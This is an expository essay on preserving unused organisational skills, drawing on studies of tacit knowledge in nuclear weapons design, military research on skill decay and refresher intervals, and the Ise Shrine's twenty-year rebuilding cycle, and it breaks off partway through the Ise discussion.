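# Exercises and rebuilding cycles that keep unused skills alive

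## What is lost when a capability goes unused

Most organisations stay good at their work because they do it every day, but some things they must be able to do get no daily practice. An army spends most years at peace. A city may go decades without an evacuation, and a weapons laboratory may keep designers on its staff although nobody has ordered a new weapon. An ability that an organisation must have but does not use in its ordinary work is a dormant capability. Automation creates more of them. Once software decides who qualifies for a welfare benefit, the officials' ability to decide goes dormant, and the government may want it back if the software fails or a court forbids its use.

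The cheapest way for an organisation to try to preserve an ability it no longer uses is to write the procedure down and file it. That may be enough for a list of people to telephone, but not for most skilled work. Sociologists who studied the design of nuclear weapons have made the fullest argument for why written procedures are not enough.

### What the documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing the work with others and cannot fully write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, named the idea and summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis takes up this line in his 2013 survey of the subject, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Nearly everyone who can ride would struggle to explain how they stay upright, and children learn by wobbling and falling while a parent holds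 the saddle, not by reading instructions.

Laboratory science depends on unwritten skill more than its published papers suggest. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Dennis recounts that other laboratories often could not build one from the papers unless they had one of Lawrence's students on hand. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists in the country, hired a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington.

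Dennis's counterexample, PCR, shows that the boundary can move. This standard method for copying DNA at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and today's users need little training beyond learning to operate it. An organisation can therefore sometimes stop depending on a tacit skill by automating it, but it then depends on the machine, and people who have the skill no longer have a reason to teach it.

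A tacit skill survives only in people who practise it and pass it on, so it can't be preserved by keeping copies, as a book can. Its loss need not be permanent, since some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age craft of shaping flint. But MacKenzie (1996) points out in *Knowing Machines* that relearning a lost skill may be no easier than inventing it was, and that nobody can be sure the recovered skill is the same one.

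### The uninvention argument

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the bomb could be uninvented, contrary to what people who discuss nuclear disarmament often say. Libraries can preserve the physics and diagrams, but if building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, the ability to build one can die out with the people who have that knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked for evidence of how much the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons depends on it.

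The founders of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, thought the hard part was producing the plutonium and enriched uranium. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, guessed that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, that autumn, called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but MacKenzie attributes most of it to practical problems that had looked simple in advance. For instance, the team had expected to buy a gun from the military that would fire one piece of uranium into another. No existing gun that an aircraft could carry fired fast enough, so the laboratory had to design one.

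This shows that correct theory was far from enough to build a working bomb. But Los Alamos could have written down the missing knowledge for others to use, so attempts to copy the bomb are a better test of whether that knowledge was tacit. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, and its design ended up noticeably different.

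It is hard to say how much of those years was due to missing know-how, because the Soviet Union was also rebuilding after a ruinous war and had to create an entire plutonium industry, which would have taken a long time with any amount of skill. Dennis gives a case without that complication. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. The failures may also have happened because the designers had chosen unfamiliar materials and techniques. Each of these cases has other possible explanations, but they all suggest that missing know-how causes delays and failures.

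The most direct evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, who described how they worked without discussing anything classified. By the late 1980s designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they did not think the programs had absorbed their skill. One said that the programs explained 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. They used the word "judgment" for knowing which parts of a program to trust and which small change in a component would matter. One of them tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

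New designers learned this judgment by working beside older ones. Interviewees estimated that a recruit with a background in the right areas of physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. Factory work also depended on human judgment. For one bonding step in a cruise missile warhead, engineers tried several instruments to tell when a metal surface was clean, but none matched the human eye.

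MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if the design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for long enough, and no new generation learned from the old one, the tacit part of the knowledge might vanish. They suggest "say, two generations", which is an illustration and not a measurement. They presumably chose it because by then the people who did the work would be gone, along with most of those they could have taught. A government that wanted the bomb again would have the diagrams but would still have to redo much of the inventing. In the article's summary, they write that nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense".

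Later designers would know that a nuclear bomb is possible, which the first designers did not, and that knowledge alone would save them effort and doubt. Some of the skill also survives in civilian nuclear power and the conventional explosives industry. And a government in a hurry might settle for a much cruder weapon than the ones these experienced designers worked on. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore claim only that recovery would be slow and more like invention than copying, not that the loss would be permanent.

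The American designers' testimony may also be biased. MacKenzie concedes that some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and that an elite whose occupation is under threat has a strong motive to call its skills irreplaceable. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, goes further, arguing that people's positions in disputes over what such knowledge contains, and how much it matters, tend to follow their interests. Later critics of the uninvention argument include the sociologist Benjamin Sims. Still, the evidence from the Soviet and British delays and the failure at Livermore does not depend on what the designers said.

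Dennis describes missing tacit knowledge as a "show slower" rather than a show stopper for a weapons programme. That is fair for a state that has a decade available. But an organisation that needs a capability for emergencies will not have it in time if rebuilding it takes five years.

### Rust, departures and broken teams

"Losing a capability" can mean at least three different things, which happen at different speeds and call for different remedies. The nuclear literature tends to treat them as one.

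The simplest loss is skill fade, in which someone who once did a task well goes without doing it for a while and then does it slowly or wrongly. Psychologists have plotted this decline as forgetting curves since the nineteenth century. The same person can remedy it by practising again, without involving anyone else.

Knowledge is also lost when experienced people leave before teaching a successor, and no amount of practice by those who remain will bring it back. If training takes ten years, as the designers estimate, a laboratory whose best designer retires in eight is already late in hiring a replacement. Even hiring on time does little good unless the two have real work to do together, since that is how the older one teaches. Records offer less protection than they seem to. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) lists ordinary causes of collective forgetting, including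 retirements, career changes, lost data, and records that disappear when their keeper dies.

Finally, a team can lose its ability to work together even while every member is still present and competent. Judgment at the weapons laboratories was partly collective. Younger designers had older ones check their results, and no design went into production without intensive review by colleagues. Members of such a group know whose doubts to take seriously and whom to call about an odd result, and little of this is written down. Reorganisation can break up the group quickly. Ritchie describes how, in the 1990s, the American defence department folded its nuclear agency into a larger body with other missions and let a senior advisory post on nuclear weapons lapse. By the end of the decade, critics complained that nuclear policy had no focal point and no centre of expertise.

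Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from the scholar Zahar Koretsky. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using a technology, but everything needed to resume is still in place. In strong decline, the materials have been destroyed or the people who understood them are gone. Ritchie wants disarmament to last, so his goal is strong decline. Anyone maintaining a dormant capability has to keep the decline weak for as long as the capability might be needed.

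### Three cases and the questions to ask of them

Three long-running practices try to do this by different means. At the Ise Shrine, a group of wooden Shinto buildings in central Japan, carpenters rebuild the principal halls every twenty years, whether or not the old ones have worn out. The custom goes back to the seventh century, with interruptions. It is the best-known example of a rebuilding cycle, the planned remaking of a whole object at fixed intervals, and it lets people who learned at one rebuilding teach at the next.

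The second case is the American weapons laboratories, which lost their main source of practice when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in the early 1990s and had few new weapons to develop. One response has been to have staff work on designs that nobody intends to produce.

Armed forces hold readiness drills, in which a unit attempts its wartime or emergency task and the result is recorded. Because the whole unit takes part, a drill can reveal failures in how people work together that individual training would miss, but it doesn't include a real enemy.

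The same questions are worth asking of any such exercise: how often people hold it, who takes part, how much of the real work it includes, what feedback participants get, and who judges the result.

The interval between exercises has to suit the kind of loss. Exercises frequent enough to keep individuals in practice may do nothing to replace skills lost to retirement if the same veterans take part each time. Exercises also need to include enough of the real work. The physicists who drew up the early plans for Los Alamos had the central idea right but underestimated how hard the gun, the metalwork and the casting of explosives would be. An exercise that stopped at the idea would have gone well and missed those problems.

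Feedback is harder to arrange because the real event that would supply it does not happen. The nuclear weapons laboratories found this out during a voluntary halt in testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Retired staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that, with no tests to check their computer calculations against, people came to believe them more as the halt went on, especially once some senior colleagues had left. After testing resumed, one underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

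Disuse can also weaken the judgment of the people who certify that something works. In 1993, Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future as it faced a permanent end to nuclear testing. One of them found it "scary" that many people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially ones they had designed.

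## How fast unused skill fades and how often it must be practised

Skill fade is easier to measure than the loss of experienced staff or the break-up of a team. Researchers train people, test them, and test them again after some weeks without practice. Armies have paid for much of this research, because reservists may get formal training only once or twice a year and must still be able to do the job when called up. The results can help an organisation set its refresher interval, the time between two practice sessions of the same skill.

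### The average loss

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled existing experiments. They narrowed about 3,600 citations to about fifty articles on studies that tested adults on work-related or complex tasks, both at the end of training and after a known period without practice. After removing 11 extreme results, they had 178 from 8,719 people.

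The experiments scored performance in different units, so Arthur and colleagues converted each loss into an effect size, d. This is the average score at the later test minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1 means the average person at the later test does worse than about 84 percent of people did at the end of training.

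A d of −1.4 after a year implies that the average participant would rank below about 92 percent of the freshly trained group. It doesn't show what percentage of the skill a person has lost. The article confuses the two when it claims that the average participant performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level.

Across all 178 results the average d was −0.95. By length of non-use, the figures were:

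| Time without practice | Average loss (d) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

People lost nothing within a day and a great deal within a week. After that the loss rises and falls, and it looks smaller at one to three months than at one week. This probably doesn't mean that people improved by waiting, because each row comes from different experiments with different tasks, and the table doesn't follow one group of people over time. Arthur and colleagues had hoped to fit a forgetting curve, but the data were too lopsided for the statistics they needed.

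The type of task affected fading about as much as the time without practice did. Mental tasks faded more (−1.15) than physical ones (−0.75), and tasks scored on accuracy faded about three times as much (−1.00) as tasks scored on speed (−0.32). Earlier reviewers had reported that fixed sequences, such as a checklist, fade faster than continuous activities, such as steering. In the pooled data the continuous tasks faded more, but Arthur and colleagues suspect an artefact, since most of the continuous tasks in their collection were also mental ones.

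The largest gap was between people who took the second test under the same conditions as the first (−0.94) and people who took it in a different place or format (−2.07). The second figure is based on only four results, so its size is very uncertain. The greater loss under changed conditions is still worrying for anyone preparing for emergencies, which rarely resemble the classroom.

### Forecasting which tasks soldiers will forget

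In the early 1980s the US Army Research Institute sponsored a method for predicting how fast soldiers would forget a particular task, because a unit commander can't work out what to practise next month from an average over many tasks. *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) describes the method, called the User's Decision Aid. Someone who knows the task answers ten questions about it, and each answer earns points, so the soldiers don't need to be tested.

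| Feature of the task | Answer that earns most | Answer that earns least |
|---|---|---|
| Job aid, such as a manual or checklist | Yes (1) | No (0) |
| Quality of the job aid | Excellent (56) | Poor (1) |
| Number of steps | One (25) | More than ten (0) |
| Steps in a definite order | None (10) | Some but not all (0) |
| Built-in signs that you are doing it right | For every step (22) | None (0) |
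| Time limit | None (40) | Hard to meet (0) |
| Mental demands | Almost none (37) | Very complex (0) |
| Facts to memorise | None (20) | More than eight (0) |
| Difficulty of those facts | Nothing to remember (34) | Very hard (0) |
| Physical skill | Considerable (16) | Small amount (0) |

The user adds up the points and subtracts 80. The result, U, is the forecast percentage of soldiers who can still do the task after eight weeks without practice. For any other number of weeks, Y, the forecast is 100 × (U/100)^(Y/8).

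An invented task has eight steps in a fixed order and no job aid. The soldier can tell whether a few of the steps have gone right, the time limit is easy to meet, the thinking is simple, and there are five easy facts to remember. The task scores 12 + 5 + 0 + 11 + 35 + 28 + 13 + 31 = 135 points, with none for physical skill. U is then 55, so the forecast is that 55 percent of soldiers can do the task after eight weeks and 30 percent after sixteen. If the time limit becomes hard to meet, the task loses 35 points and the eight-week forecast drops to 20 percent.

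Rose and colleagues set most of the points by finding the values that best matched results for 54 infantry and basic training tasks about two months after training. An early version accounted for 79 percent of the variation between tasks. No task in that set had an excellent job aid, so the researchers had to choose the points for that answer themselves.

Some independent evidence supports giving job aids a lot of weight. In the first year of the project, vehicle mechanics worked with technical manuals open beside them. After two months without practice they were slower, but they averaged less than one error per task. A good manual can apparently get people who already know the trade and the tools through a routine task, which limits the case against relying on written procedures. The manual also has to be usable on the job, and artillery soldiers could hardly keep theirs open while using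 both hands to take apart a heavy breech mechanism.

To check the method, the researchers trained about 140 artillery soldiers at Fort Ord, California, on 22 tasks and retested them at two-month intervals. Soldiers passed a task only if they got every step right. The correlation between forecast and actual pass rates was 0.91 at the first retest, 0.61 at the second and 0.71 at the third, where 1 is a perfect correlation. So the method was good at ranking tasks by how well soldiers retained them.

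Its forecasts of how many soldiers would pass were much less accurate. At the first retest, the average forecast was 71 percent and 75 percent passed. By the third, the forecast was 41 percent and 79 percent passed. This was probably because the soldiers had been practising. Between about 45 and 70 percent of them reported individual training on a typical task between tests, so the experiment didn't measure six months of real disuse.

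The good correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Rose and colleagues call the artillery results a "true" test because they had not used those tasks to set the points. But they also report choosing the shape of the forgetting curve by trying several dozen formulas against the artillery results. They added the question about time limits after seeing that their forecasts for timed artillery tasks were too high, then recalculated the points with the artillery tasks included. The method may still be sound, but this evidence doesn't show how well it would work on new tasks.

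The soldiers mostly forgot steps that nothing in front of them prompted. When aligning the howitzer's telescope with its barrel, they had to subtract 2.3 units from the elevation because of an offset hole in the gun, and they consistently forgot this or got the sum wrong. In another task, many had memorised a sequence of settings without understanding its purpose, so when they muddled the order they declared a working instrument faulty.

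### Fifty-four captains, eight weeks later

Office work is more like operating software than assembling a machine gun. In *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills among Infantry Captains Career Course Students*, Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues (2007) tested 54 infantry captains on FBCB2, a computer system that shows vehicles' positions on a shared map and carries orders and reports between them. The captains took a two-day course and a 13-task test immediately afterwards, then a slightly altered version of the test eight weeks later. None reported using the system in between.

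The captains completed 72 percent of the tasks correctly the first time and 62 percent the second, and their average time rose from 28 to 35 minutes. Performance held up fairly well on most tasks but became significantly worse on three. The share of captains who could create a route and leave it displayed, for example, fell from 46 to 26 percent. They scored 40 percent on a written test of facts about the system at first and 38 percent later, but this small drop is weak evidence of good retention because the first score was already low.

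Some of the errors were not caused by forgetting. When the captains searched the address book for the commander, the software displayed the deputy commander, and eight of them addressed a text message to the wrong officer because they didn't check. Each time, 85 percent of the captains completed that task correctly. A refresher course that only repeated the original training would probably not correct this mistake.

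The overall loss may have been unusually small. Of the 54 captains, 72 percent had used FBCB2 in combat, often for many months. The six who had never used it before the course were the only group whose score on the individual parts of the tasks fell significantly. Of the 77 captains who took the first test, 23 didn't return. Goodwin and colleagues found no significant differences between those who returned and those who didn't, but the missing captains had scored somewhat lower on the practical test, 22.8 points out of 35 against 27.4.

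An earlier Army experiment by Sanders in 1999, which Goodwin and colleagues discuss, found a much steeper drop on an older vehicle system. After only 30 days, the number of soldiers who could still do a set of map-drawing tasks had fallen by 52 percent. They had no previous training on the system. Sanders also counted only people who had passed the first test, and some of those had probably passed partly by luck, which would exaggerate the fall. With results this far apart, I would not want to quote a single rate of decay for "computer skills", and neither

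 should anyone who plans refresher training.

Commanders can't easily guess who has forgotten. Training history, combat use, self-rated ability, computer experience and the written test together explained only about 25 to 32 percent of the variation in practical scores. The half of the captains who opened the system's help pages during the second test did worse on average than the rest, presumably because those already struggling were the ones who looked for help.

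### What kind of practice lasts

One way to slow forgetting is overlearning, which means continuing to practise after the first correct performance. Earlier reviewers thought it was the most important influence on retention, according to Arthur and colleagues' summary. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect in their own data, but just 30 of their 178 results included information on overlearning, and the amounts of extra practice were all similar.

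The artillery experiment was a more direct test. Each soldier practised half the tasks until they had performed them correctly once, and the other half until they had done so three times. The extra practice seemed to help a little at the first retest, but the advantage soon disappeared. Of 164 comparisons, 16 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about eight. Rose and colleagues concluded that the extra practice, which was only two more repetitions on the same day, had brought no lasting benefit, but they allowed that more practice might have.

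Army reviewers disagree about spaced practice, which spreads the same amount of practice over separate sessions. Rose and colleagues concluded from earlier Army experiments that spacing out repetitions helps people remember. Goodwin (2006), in *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills*, lists spacing among the things to avoid when teaching digital systems. He also cites one review that found no effect on physical skills and another that found a major effect on mental ones. The disagreement may be partly about goals, since Goodwin points out that teaching people quickly can conflict with teaching them so that they remember. Retention matters more for unused skills, which favours spacing, at least for mental work.

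People can also practise without doing the task, which takes fewer resources. A 1994 meta-analysis by Driskell, Copper and Moran found that rehearsing a procedure in their heads helps people, more so with mental tasks than with physical ones. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people did this, because they counted it as practice. Watching a colleague is probably a weaker substitute for doing the task, because people who watch a correct performance don't find out which steps they would have missed, and the artillery soldiers' main problem was missed steps.

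Relearning is usually much faster than learning. Psychologists call the difference savings. If a task took ten attempts to learn and takes two to relearn, the savings are 80 percent. The Army mechanics were back to standard within two attempts after their two-month break, though they had their manuals. An organisation can therefore let a skill slip if it will have a week's warning in which to retrain people, but it must keep them ready all the time if it will have only an hour's.

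### Working out a refresher interval

The simplest model of forgetting is R = exp(−t/S), where R is the share of people who can still do the task after time t. S measures how durable the skill is, and is the time after which about 37 percent of people can still do the task. To keep R above 0.8, the interval between refreshers must be shorter than −S × ln(0.8), or about 0.223 × S.

The Army forecast uses the same formula in another form, with S = 8/ln(100/U) weeks. It gives very different refresher intervals for two of the artillery tasks. Selecting the right powder charge had a U of 94, so S is about 129 weeks and soldiers would need a refresher every 29 weeks, or roughly two sessions a year. Aligning the telescope had a U of 32, so S is about 7 weeks and they would need a refresher every 11 days, or roughly 33 sessions a year.

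Real curves differ from the formula for several reasons. One is that the formula starts at 100 percent, while performance at the end of training is often lower. If only 90 percent of people can do the task when the course ends, the interval shrinks by almost half. The captains completed 72 percent of their tasks on the day they finished, so by that standard they needed more training before moving on to refreshers.

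The formula also has a constant rate of loss, but a real job mixes durable and fragile skills. For a job split equally between the powder task and the telescope task, the average forecast is 63 percent after eight weeks and 43 percent after 24. A single constant-rate curve through the eight-week figure would give 25 percent at 24 weeks. Averages like this fall quickly and then flatten, so a forecast based on an early test overstates the later loss.

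Each refresher probably also raises S, making the skill more durable, so the interval can grow as people gain experience. If a commander never changes the interval, one short enough for newcomers will waste time once they are experienced, and one set for the average person will let newcomers' skills fade before their next refresher.

Finally, the result depends on how the task is scored. At the second artillery retest, only 9 percent of soldiers selected ammunition without an error, yet the average soldier got roughly two-thirds of the steps right. All-or-nothing marking lowers pass rates most for long procedures. Someone with a 90 percent chance of remembering each of ten independent steps has only a 35 percent chance of a perfect run.

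The formula is good enough for a first guess. After that it's better to test people at the end of the interval, without warning, so they don't revise first, and then shorten or lengthen the interval according to what they can do.

### Months of disuse, not decades

Half of the 178 results that Arthur and colleagues pooled come from gaps of a week or less, and 88 percent come from laboratories. Only 14 cover gaps of more than six months, and three of those cover more than a year. The results therefore provide almost no evidence on how to keep a skill alive for twenty years.

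The tasks are also narrow, and most have a right answer that an examiner can tick off. The Army method has a category for very complex mental demands, but none of the 54 tasks used to set its original points belonged in it. The artillery soldiers were tested individually, so their scores are weak evidence of how a crew loses its habits of working together. Arthur and colleagues list team skills among the subjects that still needed study.

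Nearly everyone in these experiments had also learned the task recently, unlike a weapons designer who needed ten years to develop judgement, or an official who has never decided a difficult benefit claim without software. The official has no earlier skill to refresh, so someone who has the skill must teach it from the beginning.

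## Handing skill to the next generation: the rebuilding of Ise Shrine every twenty years

People can teach a skill only while they still have it, so experts have to work with beginners before retiring. Carpenters at the Ise Shrine get this chance about every twenty years, when they rebuild the main halls from new timber. The current rebuilding, the 63rd, began in May 2025 and should end in October 2033.

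Ise has two main shrines, an Inner Shrine for the sun goddess Amaterasu and an Outer Shrine, about four miles away, for the deity of food, clothing and shelter. Each has two plots side by side. Carpenters build the new hall on the empty plot while the old hall is still in use. Priests then move the deity across at night, and workers take the old hall apart afterward.

### Eight and a half years of work

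Carpenters rebuild only the two main shrines and fourteen affiliated ones, out of 125 in the whole complex, according to MLIT's *Ise Jingu (long version)* (2018), a text prepared for Japan's land and transport ministry. The Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū* counts over sixty structures at those sixteen shrines, including treasure houses and fences. *Understanding true “sustainability” as demonstrated by Ise Jingu’s 2000-year-old traditions*, on the prefecture's tourism site Visit Mie, gives about 170, including gates. News reports usually say that all 125 buildings come down, which seems to be a misunderstanding. Examples are The Independent's *Why Japan’s most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years*, which carries an Associated Press report, and National Geographic's *This iconic shrine in Japan is rebuilt every 20 years* (2026).

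For each rebuilding, the Encyclopedia of Shinto lists 14,000 pieces of timber, 25,000 sheaves of reed for the roofs, and 1,576 garments and sacred treasures that craftsmen make anew, including looms, weapons and musical instruments. The Independent puts the cost at $390 million, and National Geographic reports that more than 2,000 artisans take part. The encyclopedia also lists 122,000 carpenters, which must mean days of work rather than people. Most of the building takes about four years, so at 250 working days a year that would be a crew of roughly 120.

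The dates for the current rebuilding come from the local rebuilding committee's leaflet, *御樋代木奉迎奉曳* (2025), and a page by the regional tourist board, Iseshima Kanko, titled *Shikinen Sengu, the largest ritual at Ise Jingu, conducted every 20 years*.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Priests ask the mountain deities for permission to fell trees |
| June 2025 | The first sacred logs reach Ise |
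| May to August, 2026 and 2027 | Residents haul building timber to the shrines |
| November 2029 | The new bridge to the Inner Shrine opens |
| March 2032 | Priests and builders raise the ridgepole |
| July and August 2033 | Residents lay white pebbles around the new halls |
| October 2033 | Priests transfer the deities |

Much of the rebuilding needs no special skill. About 3,000 residents pulled ten logs through the city on one Saturday in May 2026, according to Wood Central's *3,000 White-Robed Locals Haul Cypress for Sacred Ise Jingu Rebuild* (2026). The hauling was once a duty for people living on shrine land and is now a festival. It involves residents in the rebuilding, which probably helps public support, but the carpentry depends on a much smaller group.

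### One carpenter and three rebuildings

In the usual account, a carpenter works on his first rebuilding as a learner in his twenties, returns as a skilled worker in his forties and supervises in his sixties. A Kankomie tourism page makes the more cautious claim that some skilled workers from one rebuilding return for the next and form the core group that passes on the techniques.

Takami Kawai, who worked on the 2013 rebuilding, fits this account only in part, because he arrived with a trade and learned how to practise it at Ise. He told Kyoto Journal that he was already working as a roof thatcher when he mentioned the coming rebuilding during a break. A colleague who was working on the preparations offered to pass on his interest, which Kawai took for a joke until the organisers asked for his CV. He passed their tests and stayed for three and a half years, having missed the first half-year,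 when the bridge is rebuilt.

He describes the pace as slow and solemn, with each carpenter taking one small step a day and nobody rushing ahead in order to rest later. He thinks a good craftsman meets the specification exactly, and that an extra touch is as much a failure as an omission. This makes the result fairly easy to judge. For a few months in every twenty years the old and new halls stand next to each other, and the Japanese builders' federation Nikkenren (2013) sent 38 people from its member firms to study the pairs in October 2013. But the carpenters at Ise only practise copying a design, so a similar cycle would do less for people whose job is to decide what to build.

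Kawai has since set up his own company. He spends most of his time on traditional construction and teaching carpentry, including at a new craft school for international students. He intends to return for the next rebuilding and work on it from start to finish. He will then be able to show newcomers how the work is done at Ise, though he will have gained his general skill on other jobs.

The shrine also keeps some people in work continuously. Yukio Lippit, a Harvard historian of art and architecture, told The Independent that ten carpenters' studios are permanently based there and that others come in for the rebuilding. The shrine also runs its own woodworking yard. The resident studios look like a trained core, a group kept in practice who can train a full workforce again.

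Soju Ikeda, who runs a lumber company in the region that supplies the timber, comes closer to the usual account. At 24, he attended the ceremonial felling only as his grandfather's driver. He was presumably about 44 at the next one, and in 2025, at about 64, he was managing a society that preserves the old felling technique.

### Why the interval cannot be much longer

To be sure of attending two rebuildings, one as a learner and one as a teacher, a carpenter must work for at least twice the interval between them, which at Ise means forty years. With a shorter career, it depends on when he starts. If rebuildings come every T years and he works for L years, with L between T and 2T, his chance of attending a second is (L − T)/T. At Ise, a carpenter who works for thirty years therefore has an even chance of attending two rebuildings and otherwise attends one.

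A carpenter who works for 45 years, from age 18 to 63, will see at least two rebuildings, and one in four will see three. If the cycle were five years, the length proposed for nuclear weapon designers, the same career would include nine.

If equal numbers join the trade every year and everyone works for 45 years, the share of the last crew still working at the next rebuilding is (45 − gap)/45, where the gap is the number of years between rebuildings. Each year of delay therefore lowers that share by 1/45, or about 2 percentage points.

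| Years since the last rebuilding | Share of the last crew still working | Most experience any of them had last time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56 percent | 25 years |
| 24 | 47 percent | 21 years |
| 40 | 11 percent | 5 years |
| 60 | None | None |

Missing one cycle therefore does much more harm than the doubled gap suggests. It leaves one in nine of the old crew, all of whom were beginners last time and saw the work without directing it. After two missed cycles, nobody is left. These figures are optimistic because they leave out people who change trades, fall ill or die. If a third of the crew left early, about 37 percent would remain after the normal twenty-year gap.

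The 24-year row matches a real gap in the rebuilding committee's list, between the rebuildings of 1929 and 1953, with the war and Japan's defeat in between. The shrine lost perhaps a sixth of its potential teachers through the four-year delay, which it could survive. It would have had much more trouble surviving a further sixteen-year delay.

### Eleven idle years, or nineteen

Each rebuilding takes nine years, which leaves about eleven idle years in every twenty. The last one ended in October 2013, and the present one began in May 2025. The staff who plan the work, order materials and deal with suppliers therefore spend nearly half their time on a rebuilding.

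Most individual trades are idle for longer. Kawai's part of the work took four years, leaving sixteen idle. The ceremonial woodcutters have even less to do. They use only axes, cutting into the trunk from three sides until it falls in the intended direction. *「伝統技術継承への協力」式年遷宮御船代祭御杣山伐木の儀* (Forestry Agency of Japan, 2025) describes how ten members of a local preservation society and five foresters from the shrine felled a 300-year-old cypress, 96 centimetres thick, in about two hours. In May 2026 the agency reported another felling by seven members. These ceremonial fellings take place within about a year of each other, and if the pattern holds, the next will come some nineteen years later.

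Experiments on skill fade found large losses within weeks, and almost none ran for more than a year. A delicate skill is unlikely to survive eleven or nineteen years of disuse, so the rebuilding can't by itself keep each person in practice. Carpenters stay in practice by working on other traditional buildings, and woodcutters need their preservation societies. Unlike ordinary jobs, the rebuilding lets them do this particular work at full size with people who have done it before.

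Spectators gain less from the felling. Trainees on a forestry course watched in September 2025 and local schoolchildren watched in May 2026, but none of them used an axe. Watching may well recruit future woodcutters.

### Did anyone choose twenty years to pass on skills?

No early document explains why the shrine is rebuilt every twenty years, so none of the theories about the interval can be confirmed. The popular explanation is that the shrine chose it so that each generation of carpenters could teach the next. Wood Central's *Japan Kicks Off Sacred Ise Shrine Rebuild Using 13,000 Cypress Trees* describes passing on joinery as one of two purposes that the shrine treats as inseparable. Historians are much less sure that this explains the interval. Four specialists debated the question at Kogakkan University in July 2013 and considered seven theories (Okada, Katsuyama and colleagues, *シンポジウム「伊勢の式年遷宮を考える」*).

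One rival explanation for the twenty-year interval is that ancient law allowed rice to be stored for up to twenty years. Rice paid for the rebuilding, so the government may have rebuilt when the stock reached its limit. Another theory links the interval to the calendar, because a new moon falls on the winter solstice about every nineteen years. Others are based on the average reign of ancient emperors or the belief that twenty was a special number. Decay is another possible reason, since the pillars stand directly in the ground and the roofs are thatch. Satoru Otowa, the shrine's vice head of public relations, calls two decades the natural lifespan of such a roof. In *A virtuous circle* (Takahashi, 2023), he says the repetition is "also" for passing traditions down.

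The sharpest doubts about the skill theory came from Tatsumi Yoshikawa, a priest who was then the shrine's head of publicity. He told the symposium that the theory could not be true of ancient times, because people lived to between twenty and thirty on average and so could not have progressed from apprentice to experienced worker to master. He still wanted to keep the theory, because it has value today and helps to explain why handwork matters.

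Yoshikawa's argument is weaker than it looks. Deaths in childhood account for much of the low average lifespan in ancient populations, and a man who had lived long enough to become a carpenter could often expect to reach fifty. A working life from 15 to 50 would have let three in four carpenters work on a second rebuilding. The skill theory is possible but lacks evidence. Okada, a historian at the university, thought that most of the explanations were later rationalisations. The strict twenty-year cycle dates only from after the early period. Until the Middle Ages, the practice was to rebuild once within twenty years, with gaps of eighteen, nineteen or sometimes twenty-one years.

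The cycle still passes on skills today, even if nobody designed it to. But this evidence weakens any claim that ancient planners discovered the right interval for training. Other organisations should work out their own interval from the careers of their staff.

The long survival of Ise's rebuilding cycle is also a poor guide to how well such cycles last, because people remember Ise for having continued. Yoshikawa pointed out that the Sumiyoshi, Katori and Kashima shrines used to rebuild every twenty years too, but could no longer afford it by the early thirteenth century. *Ise Jingu*, a slide from the British conservation institute IHBC, names Ise and Izumo as the only major Japanese examples of total rebuilding and adds that Izumo's rebuilding has been less systematic.

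### A century without a rebuilding

Ise's own cycle also broke down. The Inner Shrine was rebuilt in 1462 and then not again until 1585, a gap of 123 years. The Outer Shrine went even longer without rebuilding, about 130 years, until 1563. For centuries the court had paid for the work with a special rice levy on the provinces, and rebuilding stopped when that system failed during the civil wars.

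By these dates, nobody completed a regular rebuilding at either shrine between 1462 and 1563. By the arithmetic above, a gap of sixty years leaves no one who has done the work, and after 101 years no one alive can have seen a rebuilding.

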